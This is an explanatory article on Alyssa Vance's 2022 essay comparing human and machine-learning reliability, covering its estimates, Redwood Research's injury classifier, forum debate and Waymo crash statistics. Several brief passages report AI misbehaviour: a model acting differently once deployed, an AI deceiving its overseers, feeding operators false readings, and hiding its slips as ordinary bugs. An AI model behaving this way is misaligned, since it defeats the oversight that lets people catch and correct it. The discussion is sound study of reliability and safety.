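# Alyssa Vance's "Humans are very reliable agents" (2022) and how its argument held up

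## What the 2022 post argued, and whether its sums are right

Alyssa Vance posted the short essay *Humans are very reliable agents* on 16 June 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. Vance, who had worked on AI for the McDonald's drive-through, wanted to explain why some kinds of AI were succeeding while others seemed stuck. Vance proposed that people avoid disaster in everyday work far more reliably than machine-learning systems perform their tasks, and that the usual ways of scoring those systems hide the gap.

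In mid-2022, deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, was producing fast gains in language and images. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write fluent prose, and image generators could turn a line of text into a picture. Driverless cars had a longer history but had achieved much less. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, before the 2012 success of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. Vance pointed out that thirteen years later Google's cars still did not operate at large scale, and that aggressive forecasts had repeatedly failed.

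### The argument

Vance's explanation depends on the difference between average-case performance and the catastrophic-failure rate. Average-case performance is how often a system is right on typical inputs, and most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure this. The catastrophic-failure rate is how often a disaster happens per mile, flight, task or decision. Vance calls the complement of this rate "worst-case reliability". Engineers often express such figures in nines. A 99.9% success rate is three nines, or one failure in a thousand, and each added nine cuts failures tenfold.

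Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to a benchmark score, so a team working for the score has little reason to do it. For some uses the lower accuracy is fine, since someone who gets a bad paragraph from GPT-3 can delete it. But a car that misjudges one junction in ten thousand is unfit for the road, and the same error rate would be unacceptable in surgery or in flying an airliner. People already do these jobs at the required standard, so a machine that replaces them has to match it.

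The argument also depends on how much work each additional nine takes, which Vance wrote is "typically another unit of engineering effort". If that is right, a system that has four nines and needs ten still has most of its development ahead of it, even though its average score is nearly perfect, and a convincing demonstration is little help in predicting when the product will be ready. Vance gives no measurements for the effort each nine takes. If one better method could add several nines at once, a large gap might close quickly.

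The post does offer an anecdote about the McDonald's drive-through, where Vance's team achieved reliability by taking away most of what the language model could do. The team never let the model generate text. People approved every line of spoken dialogue beforehand and engineered the conversation by hand.

### The estimates

Vance presented the numbers as Fermi estimates, rough calculations from round figures that are meant to be right to within about a factor of ten. Each one divides the exposure (the number of miles, flights, tasks or decisions in which a disaster could have happened) by the number of disasters.

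| Activity | Inputs | Failure rate | Percentage in the post | Correct percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, US | 1 death per 100 million miles; 100 decisions a mile | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 99.999999999% | 99.99999999% |
| Commercial flying | 40 million flights a year; a "handful" of fatal crashes; 100 chances to crash per flight | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.99999999% | 99.9999999% |
| Civilian shooting, US | 10 billion rounds bought a year; 500 accidental deaths | 1 in 20,000,000 | 99.999995% | 99.999995% |
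| Military shooting | 1 billion rounds; 10 accidental deaths a year | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.9999999% | 99.999999% |
| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations; 200 chances to kill the patient in each | 1 in 60,000,000 | 99.999998% | 99.999998% |
| McDonald's staff | 70 million customers a day; 1 news story a year about racist abuse; 10% of incidents reach the news | 1 in 2,500,000,000 | 99.99999996% | 99.99999996% |

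The ratios all follow from their inputs, provided that a "handful" of crashes means four. But the percentages for driving, flying and military shooting each have one nine too many, which makes the implied failure rate a tenth of what the ratio gives. A failure rate of 1 in 10ⁿ should give n nines, counting the two before the decimal point. These are the three cases where the ratio is an exact power of ten, so the percentage is all nines and an extra one is easy to type.

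The slip doesn't weaken the argument. Vance put drivers "around five orders of magnitude" ahead of a very good deep-learning model, and that comparison uses the correct ratio. The best machine figure in the post implies roughly one failure in 33,000, which is about 300,000 times the drivers' rate of one in 10 billion. The percentages seem not to have been fixed, since a July 2026 copy of *Humans are very reliable agents* still shows all three.

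The driving death rate Vance used holds up well. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, gives 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles for 2019, 1.38 for 2021, 1.34 for 2022 and a projected 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. Vance expected quibbles about pandemic years, but the best and worst years since 2014 differ by only about a tenth of a nine. States differ somewhat more, with 2025 projections ranging from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, a spread of about half a nine.

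The post's estimate for flying is a little generous. *The World of Air Transport in 2019*, by the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, records six fatal accidents in scheduled operations that year. With Vance's figures of 40 million flights and 100 chances of failure per flight, that is one failure in about 670 million chances. For 2025, the airlines' trade association IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or one in about 480 million at the same 100 chances per flight. Both results are within a factor of about two of the post's figure, well within the accuracy expected of a Fermi estimate.

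The less certain numbers are the multipliers that convert a mile, a flight or an operation into a number of decisions. A hundred decisions a mile means a hundred a minute at 60 miles an hour, and commenters soon objected that few of them are matters of life and death. Each factor of a hundred adds two nines of reliability by assumption. Without the multipliers, the post's inputs give eight nines per mile driven, seven per flight and about five and a half per cosmetic operation.

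The two shooting estimates are the strongest in the set because they need no such multiplier, although the civilian one counts rounds bought rather than rounds fired. The McDonald's estimate is the weakest. Vance assumed that one incident in ten reached the news. If only one in a thousand did, the staff's estimated reliability would fall by two nines.

### The two machine figures

The post compares these rates with two results from machine learning. The first is that the top models level off at 99.9% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. This ceiling is accurate. In *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, An, Lee and colleagues (2020) reached 99.91%, or nine mistakes, by letting several networks vote, while their single networks averaged about 99.7%. They chose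 the best combination by its score on the test images, which slightly inflates the result.

Part of the remaining error comes from wrong labels in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked five crowd workers to check each one. The workers rejected 15 of MNIST's 10,000 test labels, and for ten of those a majority agreed on a different digit. A program that agreed with the majority on those ten images could score at most 99.90%. The best system of An and colleagues scored higher, so it must have reproduced at least one of the ten wrong labels.

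A commenter on the post, gwern, made much the same complaint, that 99.9% on such data is "pretty much 100%". Vance edited the passage and replied that 99.9% is as good as perfect for some tasks and nowhere near it for others, such as operating heavy machinery, and that researchers design most models and tests with the first kind in mind. On that view, the MNIST figure is a good example of a field that had stopped measuring at 99.9%, but it is weak evidence of how reliable a network could become. Even a flawless score on 10,000 images would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

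The other figure, 99.997%, comes from Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group. It describes a text generator with a filter attached, though the post attributes it to Redwood's "text generation models". In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction. They defined a "catastrophe" as any added sentence that introduced or worsened a physical injury. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence, and the system kept generating new ones until the classifier accepted one. The team set the cut-off so strictly that the classifier rejected more than half of the proposals, but human raters still found the accepted text about as good as unfiltered text.

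To measure failures, contractors labelled 100,033 excerpts, each with a randomly generated continuation. In total, 2,447 continuations (about 2.4%) contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of them. In one, a character mentions somebody who has died; in the other, a remark about a "past life" implies a death. Ziegler and colleagues then gave extra weight to prompts whose continuations the filter usually rejects, since a plain count would underrepresent them, and estimated a failure rate of 0.003%, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.007%.

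The 99.997% figure describes ordinary inputs, drawn at random from the same pool of stories as the training data. That makes it a catastrophic-failure rate, and in this respect a fairer counterpart to deaths per mile than the MNIST score. It is not a worst-case figure in the strict sense, which would describe the hardest input anyone could find. The human figures are not worst cases either, since they average over all drivers and all roads.

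The 0.003% figure came from the baseline classifier, before the team applied adversarial training, the technique that the project set out to test. In adversarial training, people search for inputs that fool a model, and the team retrains the model on what they find. After the full course of this training, the estimate was 0.002%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with the data available.

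The classifier did much worse when people searched for inputs that would fool it. Contractors with a tool that suggested word substitutions could fool every version, and the final version only doubled the time they needed. In September 2022 the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler, conceded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz 2022) that the team "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Adversarial training had not lowered the random failure rate or removed the blatant failures. A colleague took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. Ziegler also regretted the positive tone of Redwood's first announcement. Vance wrote three months before this reassessment, but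 the paper's abstract already gave the 0.003% as a figure for in-distribution data, meaning inputs like those in training.

The Redwood result also doesn't fit well with the post's claim that each nine takes a fixed amount of effort. A single classifier with a strict cut-off reduced the failure rate from 2.4% to 0.003%, an 800-fold improvement, or nearly three nines. But the system could throw away a doubtful sentence and try again, which a car at speed cannot do. The next nine would also have been hard even to measure, because at a failure rate of 0.003% a team has to label some 33,000 random samples to expect a single failure.

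A deeper problem with comparing a driver's ten nines to Redwood's four and a half is that the driver's figure is per decision and Redwood's is per sentence, with no standard way to convert between them. A system that writes twenty-word sentences would gain more than one nine if it were scored per word, without becoming any safer. Vance's claim that people come out far ahead "whichever way you do the math" holds even under the crudest check. If each mile counts as one trial, however many decisions it involves, a driver still fails about 3,000 times less often than Redwood's system did per sentence. But whether the gap is five orders of magnitude or three depends mostly on the choice of units.

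### What followed for alignment

The post closes with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Vance saw grounds for both optimism and concern in the argument. Companies that want to sell driverless cars or automated surgery have to reduce rare disasters for immediate commercial reasons, so some of the work that safety researchers want will get done anyway, which Vance called "slightly optimistic". But much of the risk from AI lies in a small number of very bad outcomes. Commercial engineering might produce systems that look safe, and almost always are, but still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

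Vance did not explain how that would happen, but Redwood's work suggests one way. Developers can correct only the failures they find. Ziegler suspected that much of the classifier's apparent gain in robustness came from learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack, and warned that more advanced models might do the same. Each round of corrections would then improve performance on known cases but not on unknown ones.

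Ziegler also separated two kinds of failure that the post's arithmetic treats alike. The injury classifier failed because it could not interpret certain sentences correctly, and a larger model would have failed on fewer of them. The catastrophes that worried Redwood most require skill, such as breaking into the data centre where the AI runs and feeding its operators false readings. Ziegler found some hope in this, because a system capable of that would only have to refrain from doing it. But random testing is a poor check on whether it would refrain. Ziegler and colleagues had written in their paper that a system might wait until its inputs made clear that it was really in use, and misbehave only then.

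## The objections, the 2022 Review and the later forum debate

Few commenters on the post in 2022 denied that AI was still too unreliable for dangerous work. They mostly argued about what the figures for drivers, pilots and surgeons measured, and how much of the reliability was due to the people themselves. Vance, who posts on the forum as alyssavance, replied at length to only one commenter, gwern.

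### Decisions and disasters

The commenter ArthurB rejected the assumption that a driver makes 100 life-or-death decisions a mile. ArthurB wrote that drivers make many more decisions than that, but can easily correct most of the wrong ones with another decision. Someone who drifts towards the next lane steers back, and the mistake doesn't appear in accident statistics. Another commenter, avturchin, remembered reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it.

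Error correction of this kind can produce the same death rate as near-perfect judgement. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that a driver gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, fails to correct one error in 1,000, and has a fatal crash after one uncorrected error in 10,000. The chance that any one decision ends in a death is then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000,000.

A driver who makes 100 decisions a mile and gets 99.9% of them right, about as good as a top network on MNIST, makes a mistake every ten miles. If this driver leaves one mistake uncorrected every 10,000 miles and has a fatal crash every 100 million miles, the fatal crash rate matches the post's figure for American drivers. That rate is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. Three of the nines come from judgement, three from recovery, and four from the fact that most uncorrected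 errors kill nobody.

Death statistics can't be used to tell this driver from one who hardly ever makes a mistake, because they fix only the product of the three numbers. The difference matters a lot to anyone building a driverless car. A car that misjudged one situation in 1,000 would not need seven more nines of accuracy in perception if it could recover as well as the driver does. But it might recover badly, since a network that misreads a scene may well misread it again a moment later, when the scene has barely changed. If the car had the driver's 99.9% accuracy per decision but left one error in ten uncorrected, it would have a fatal crash every million miles, a hundred times as often as the driver. So Vance could still be right that people are far ahead if ArthurB's objection holds, but much of their lead would come from recovering from errors, which tests like MNIST don't measure.

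Ivan Vendrov similarly objected that accuracy at classifying things is not comparable with accuracy at avoiding catastrophe. Vendrov thought that people were probably already worse than deep learning at classifying an image in under a second, but that they were good at choosing cautious actions in unfamiliar situations, such as slowing down for something on the road that they don't understand. Vendrov guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on MNIST if they were allowed to say "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of digits.

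When Ash Gray asked how, Vendrov suggested calibrating the network, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and having it abstain whenever it is less than 90% confident. Abstaining does help, as Redwood's strict filter had shown. But with a 90% cut-off, even a calibrated network would still give some answers that have nearly a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Nobody could confirm six nines on MNIST either, because that would take about three million test images without an error, far more than MNIST contains. Gray accepted that the method might work for digits but expected each harder task to need a lot of its own engineering.

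The disputed assumption of 100 decisions per mile doesn't affect a comparison between people and machines doing the same job. If a mile contains *d* decisions, and people have *h* fatal crashes per mile and driverless cars have *m*, their failure rates per decision are *h*/*d* and *m*/*d*. The machine rate divided by the human rate is *m*/*h*, whatever *d* is. The assumption matters only when comparing a driver with something like an image classifier. Vance's post gives no value for *m*, so it had to compare drivers with classifiers.

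### Which failures count, and whose

gwern complained about MNIST's mislabelled digits and also objected to leaving out deliberate deaths. gwern argued that shooting looks safe only if one ignores suicides and homicides, and that passengers die whether a pilot crashes on purpose or because of ice on the wings. Vance answered that intentional murder is like misalignment, not error, and that pilot suicides are extremely rare.

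For pilots, the numbers support Vance. The reply cites eight possible suicides on commercial flights in fifty years, out of roughly a billion flights, or one in 125 million. The post's figures imply one fatal crash in 10 million flights, so adding the suicides would raise the failure rate by only about 8%. Including gun suicides and homicides, however, would lower the reliability estimate for civilian shooting by nearly two nines, because there are tens of thousands of these deaths a year in the United States, compared with the 500 accidental deaths in the post.

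Vance instead estimated how reliably people refrain from killing themselves on impulse. Vance assumed that one person in 20,000 kills themselves on impulse each year, that 40% of people have the means to do it within a minute, and that every waking minute is a separate decision. This gives about one failure in 3 billion decisions. Steven Weiss replied that people do not make this decision every minute, and that the thought comes up only when things are very bad. Roughly five of the estimate's nine nines come from counting minutes, a more extreme form of the weakness in the driving figure.

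Distinguishing error from intent is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the end of the post, where Vance turns to alignment. If deliberate killing is the human counterpart of misalignment, then the most relevant human record for that part of the argument includes the murders and suicides.

Weiss also argued that an agent trained to avoid shooting itself would do so more reliably than any person, since it could just sit still. But the post is about people who avoid disaster while getting a job done. Weiss's better example was MuZero, a game-playing program whose average score in the video game *Space Invaders* is several times the human baseline. It could hardly score that high if it died as often as people do. However, a program can die thousands of times in a game while it learns.

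Counting deaths may favour people over AI. The commenter Shmi suspected that people have many more near-misses than an AI would, but fewer spectacular crashes. Another forum user later counted crashes of every kind. Using figures of about one crash per 100,000 miles and several hazards per mile, this user put drivers' reliability at around six nines, four fewer than Vance did.

ArthurB and Douglas_Knight also disagreed about which drivers to count. ArthurB pointed out that the average includes drunk, tired and texting drivers, and thought a driverless car should have to match a rested driver who is paying attention. Douglas_Knight argued that if robots replaced every driver, the number of deaths would depend on how the robots compared with the mean driver, drunks included. In practice, robots replace some drivers before others. A robotaxi first replaces a taxi driver, who probably isn't drunk,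 but if robotaxis are cheap enough, they may also replace trips that drunk or tired people would have driven themselves.

None of this makes much difference to Vance's gap of five orders of magnitude. If attentive drivers were ten times safer than average, the standard would rise by one order of magnitude. But the choice of standard could decide whether a car three times as safe as the average driver is safe enough. Logan Zoellner commented in 2022, without giving figures, that computers were already better than people at highway driving, but agreed that AI failed far too often for most safety-critical work.

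### Where the reliability comes from

Bucky objected that "Humans are very reliable agents for tasks which humans are very reliable for." If people were not reliable at flying airliners, there would be no airlines, or the job would be less demanding. A list of established occupations leaves out whatever people tried and gave up as too dangerous. Another commenter, dadadarren, added that everyday jobs have developed around the mistakes people tend to make. After catastrophic human errors in early spaceflight and nuclear power, designers changed the work so that such errors were less likely to end in disaster. Those changes may not protect against the different mistakes a machine would make in the same job.

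The selection objection weakens the post's title more than its practical claim. It gives a good reason to doubt that people are reliable in general, but it doesn't help a company that wants to automate surgery, because the operation already exists and patients expect the present death rate or better. Selection also can't explain why people are reliable at things everybody does, whether or not they are good at them, such as eating and leaving buildings. Matthew Barnett quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, marvelling that a person can get through a whole life without sticking a fork in an eye or leaving by the window instead of the door.

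Several commenters credited people's surroundings for their reliability. dsj wrote that people make errors all the time, but institutions add safeguards so that one person's mistake isn't enough to cause a disaster. RedMan wondered how many of drivers' nines of reliability came from a century of work by road and vehicle engineers. romeostevensit said that joysticks allow more precise steering than wheels, but people who tested them crashed more because it was easier to make an extreme movement by accident. Unnamed observed that surgery used to be much deadlier. Since past surgeons were also human, the improvement must have come from better tools, procedures and training, including robotic help with some subtasks.

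JBlack replied that it hardly matters whether the reliability is innate, and that nobody supposes a person from 20,000 BC would make a good brain surgeon. If trained people can use accumulated knowledge and procedures and AI systems cannot, JBlack argued, people are the more reliable choice for the job.

The objection depends mostly on that "if", and whether it holds varies by safeguard. A driverless car uses the same roads, crash barriers and airbags as everyone else, so any nines of reliability they add apply to both human and machine drivers and cancel out in the comparison, just as the decisions per mile do. Safeguards that rely on people checking each other are harder to carry over. A second surgeon or pilot is useful because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas two copies of one network might well do so. This is called correlated failure, in which many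 copies of a system fail together for the same reason.

Even when no lives are at risk, the environment can favour people over machines for a long time. Gunnar_Zarncke said that engineering is simply the work of reproducing human reliability in machines, and mentioned bricklaying as a task where this was still difficult. Mo Putera supplied the essay behind the example, Brian Potter's account of a hundred years of limited success at mechanising masonry, even though the job looks ideal for a machine.

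### The 2022 Review

The LessWrong Review lets users reconsider posts after more than a year. The review of 2022's posts ran from December 2023 to January 2024. *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, which announced it, offered prizes for good reviews and asked for new information, rebuttals of key arguments, specific accounts of how a post had helped someone, and advice on improving the post.

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* records that users published 5,330 posts in 2022. Of these, 363 received the two preliminary votes required for review, and 168 of those received the one review required for the final vote. In that vote, 161 posts finished with a positive total. Redwood's reassessment of its injury classifier came 142nd.

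Vance's post is not among the 161. Most likely nobody reviewed it, so it never reached the vote. The only other possibility is that it was one of the seven posts that finished at zero or below. Vance's post was among the 50 highest-scoring posts of 2022, and in April 2025 LessWrong displayed at least one review for 41 of those 50 but none for Vance's. A July 2026 copy of the post has no review either.

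In 2024, a user called Noosphere89 deleted a comment on the post, citing "being wrong on this" but adding that discussions of AI progress still underrated reliability. The comment's text is gone, and the forum labels it a deleted comment, not a review. Noosphere89 didn't say in the notice what the mistake was, and "wrong" referred to the comment, not to Vance's post.

The missing review is therefore not evidence for or against the argument. The forum has formally recognized the post only once, in 2022, when Raemon added it to the site's curated list, calling the point "sort of simple and obvious" but helpful for showing how far AI still had to go.

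### Later debate on the forum

People kept linking to Vance's post after the Review passed it over, in at least five comments elsewhere on LessWrong between March 2024 and January 2025. One, from September 2024, was a reply to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz thought that people were holding AI to the standard of ordinary deterministic software, when it would be fairer to compare it with other people, who are "not reliable at all" outside narrow contexts. He expected AI assistants to be at least as reliable as human ones soon, and thought that for well-defined tasks buyers could have as many nines of reliability as they were willing to pay for.

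Noosphere89 disagreed, arguing that people are very reliable and that the need to match them explains much of why businesses had adopted AI more slowly than the technology industry expected. Noosphere89 conceded that Vance had exaggerated human reliability, but thought the argument would hold even if the numbers were off by one to three orders of magnitude. That is true of the driving example, where seven nines of reliability would still beat Redwood's result, but it doesn't answer ArthurB and Vendrov's objection that the two figures measure different things.

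The two positions are also fairly close, because driving and flying are among the narrow contexts that Mowshowitz exempted. Both rely on training, rules and equipment developed over decades. A personal assistant has no such system to prevent booking the wrong hotel, and the post gives no estimate for that kind of work.

In December 2024 Noosphere89 returned to the subject, calling unreliability the main obstacle that scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) had not removed. Noosphere89 made exceptions for mathematics and programming, because people can easily check the answers. Another user asked where human reliability comes from. Noosphere89 suggested that jobs are arranged to make mistakes less deadly, and that people are better than AI at detecting and correcting their own errors.

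The other user doubted the first explanation, since people seem able to become reliable at almost anything, and found the second more plausible. Noosphere89 replied that many jobs were unsafe 150 or 200 years ago and became safe through better tools, which AI had not yet used in the same way. This is close to what Unnamed and RedMan had argued in 2022, but it adds that AI systems might acquire both tools and self-correction, if these supply much of the reliability. Early research on this also came up in the thread, including training models to judge their own uncertainty and to delete a word they have just written.

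The AI researcher who posts as leogao was concerned with much lower levels of reliability than Vance was. According to leogao, a software tool that works 90% of the time feels good when someone tries it by hand but is not much use for automation, particularly when several tools run one after another. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time and there is no recovery from errors, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. The overall success rate rises to 90% if each step is 99% reliable, and to 99% if each is 99.9% reliable. If one in ten of a chatbot's answers contains a fabrication, the user has to check all ten.

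Another user answered that a tool that is 90% reliable can be useful if software can detect its failures. A crude program for collecting data from web pages might miss a tenth of them, leaving a person only that tenth to do by hand. leogao considered even this a nuisance, because the big jump in effort comes from needing any human intervention at all.

An earlier exchange, from the first years of ChatGPT, bears on Vance's claim that each nine of reliability takes another unit of engineering effort. One participant contrasted two ways to reduce errors by using more computation. One way is to run a randomised algorithm, a program that makes random choices as it runs, many times and take the majority answer. If the algorithm is right at least two-thirds of the time, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of runs. Each extra nine therefore takes the same few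 dozen additional runs, which matches Vance's rule almost exactly.

In neural networks, multiplying the computation by *k* had divided the error by only about *k*^α, with α less than one. Cutting errors tenfold would therefore mean multiplying the computation by 10^(1/α), which is always more than ten and is a hundred if α is one half. If reliability came only from making networks bigger, each extra nine would take many times as much computation as the last, and Vance's rule would be too optimistic. Majority voting avoids this only when the runs make independent mistakes, and a network that has learned something false may repeat it in every run.

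The other participant thought an AI with a fairly high error rate might still achieve high reliability the way people do. People are "quite unreliable" in some sense, this user wrote, but they become highly reliable by taking more care when the stakes are high, consulting each other and following procedures. The first participant agreed that models would come to vary their effort with the stakes, but knew of no method that would reduce the resources needed for each additional nine of reliability to a fixed amount.

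They were discussing whether an AI could deceive people without getting caught, and in that case the same techniques would work against its overseers. The first participant expected that an AI would need a conspicuous amount of computation to have a 99.9% chance of escaping notice. The other doubted this and argued that people go undercover and plan coups with simple rules, such as being nice except in the rare situation where hostility would work. These people don't need to be perfect, because much of what they do is ambiguous, and an AI's slips might likewise pass for ordinary bugs.

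## Driverless cars and surgical robots from 2022 to 2026

Vance's post gave no crash rate for driverless cars, and in 2022 there was hardly any driverless traffic to measure. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, drove about half a million miles that year with nobody at the wheel. It completed its first million driverless miles early in 2023, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police (Waymo 2023). By the spring of 2026 it was driving about half a million miles a day, enough to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on the same streets.

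### Growth and withdrawals

Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In September 2026, California alone had about 357,000 rides a week, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

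According to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), the service reached 14 cities that month. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet by region, which add up to more than 3,600 cars. About a third of them are around San Francisco, and some of the newest regions have only dozens. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

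Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival until October 2023. That month a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Much of the injury may therefore have come from the car's attempt to recover, the part of driving that ArthurB had thought people were good at. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road later that month, and US regulators later penalised it for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

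Tesla started carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its cars rely on cameras, whereas Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Tesla to compare with Waymo's, because Waymo is the only robotaxi company that regularly publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail.

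### How Waymo's cars compare with drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271 million driverless miles in five urban areas through June 2026. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, a difference of 841 crashes. In Vance's terms, Waymo is ahead of human drivers by about 1.3 nines on crashes causing serious injury or death and three-quarters of a nine on crashes causing any injury.

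These are rates per mile. Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell, as Enrico reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026).

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reported that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

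Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash records and official mileage estimates from the counties it serves, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes per mile.

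Both adjustments can work in Waymo's favour. Up to March 2026 the adjusted human rate was 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's was 0.71. Without the first adjustment, which corrects for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tested the comparison differently. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read each crash description and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. Of 736 crashes across the industry, 159 met this standard,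 and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
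| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

A ratio below 1 favours Waymo, but the pedestrian and cyclist results are inconclusive because their intervals include 1, which would mean no difference. Waymo's larger dataset is more informative on cyclists, with nine cyclist injury crashes where the human benchmark predicts 56.

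The two methods give very different human injury rates, 1.49 and 3.91 per million miles, but nearly the same reductions, 81% and 82%. This agreement is better evidence than either result alone, though the studies aren't wholly independent. Both rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that Waymo has to file, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind.

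The IIHS results also vary by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. It may also reflect where the cars drove, because Waymo drove mostly in the dense city itself, while the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland.

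Empty cars make the injury comparison look better for Waymo. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. In California, Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. If half its miles everywhere were empty, its injury crash rate per mile of passenger travel would be double the published rate, or about 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. The rate per mile of passenger travel is more relevant when a robotaxi replaces a trip in someone's own car.

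Other criticisms concern the limits of the figures. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Hawkins noted in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026) that some safety advocates called the data incomplete. The IIHS researchers warned, much as ArthurB had, that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe". David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that federal crash data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

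### Why the death rate is still uncertain

Vance's estimate for drivers was based on deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. If a fleet's true death rate is *p* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is 3, so a fleet with no deaths in *n* miles has a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on its death rate. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher than a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

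*Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper that the security writer Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, calculated that such a demonstration would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. It estimated that the fleets of that time would need decades or centuries to drive that far. Waymo's fleet is now large enough to drive 250 million miles in about 15 months. If it kept up its spring pace after June, it had reached roughly 360 million miles by early December 2026.

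At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, though a Waymo doesn't appear to have caused either crash. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another car then struck the rider.

If these crashes count, the human benchmark has to include drivers who were involved in a fatal crash without causing it. The IIHS data include them, with 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars that kills one person counts as two involvements. At that rate, people would have had about one fatal involvement in the 50 million miles that the IIHS studied, so Waymo's record of none was unremarkable.

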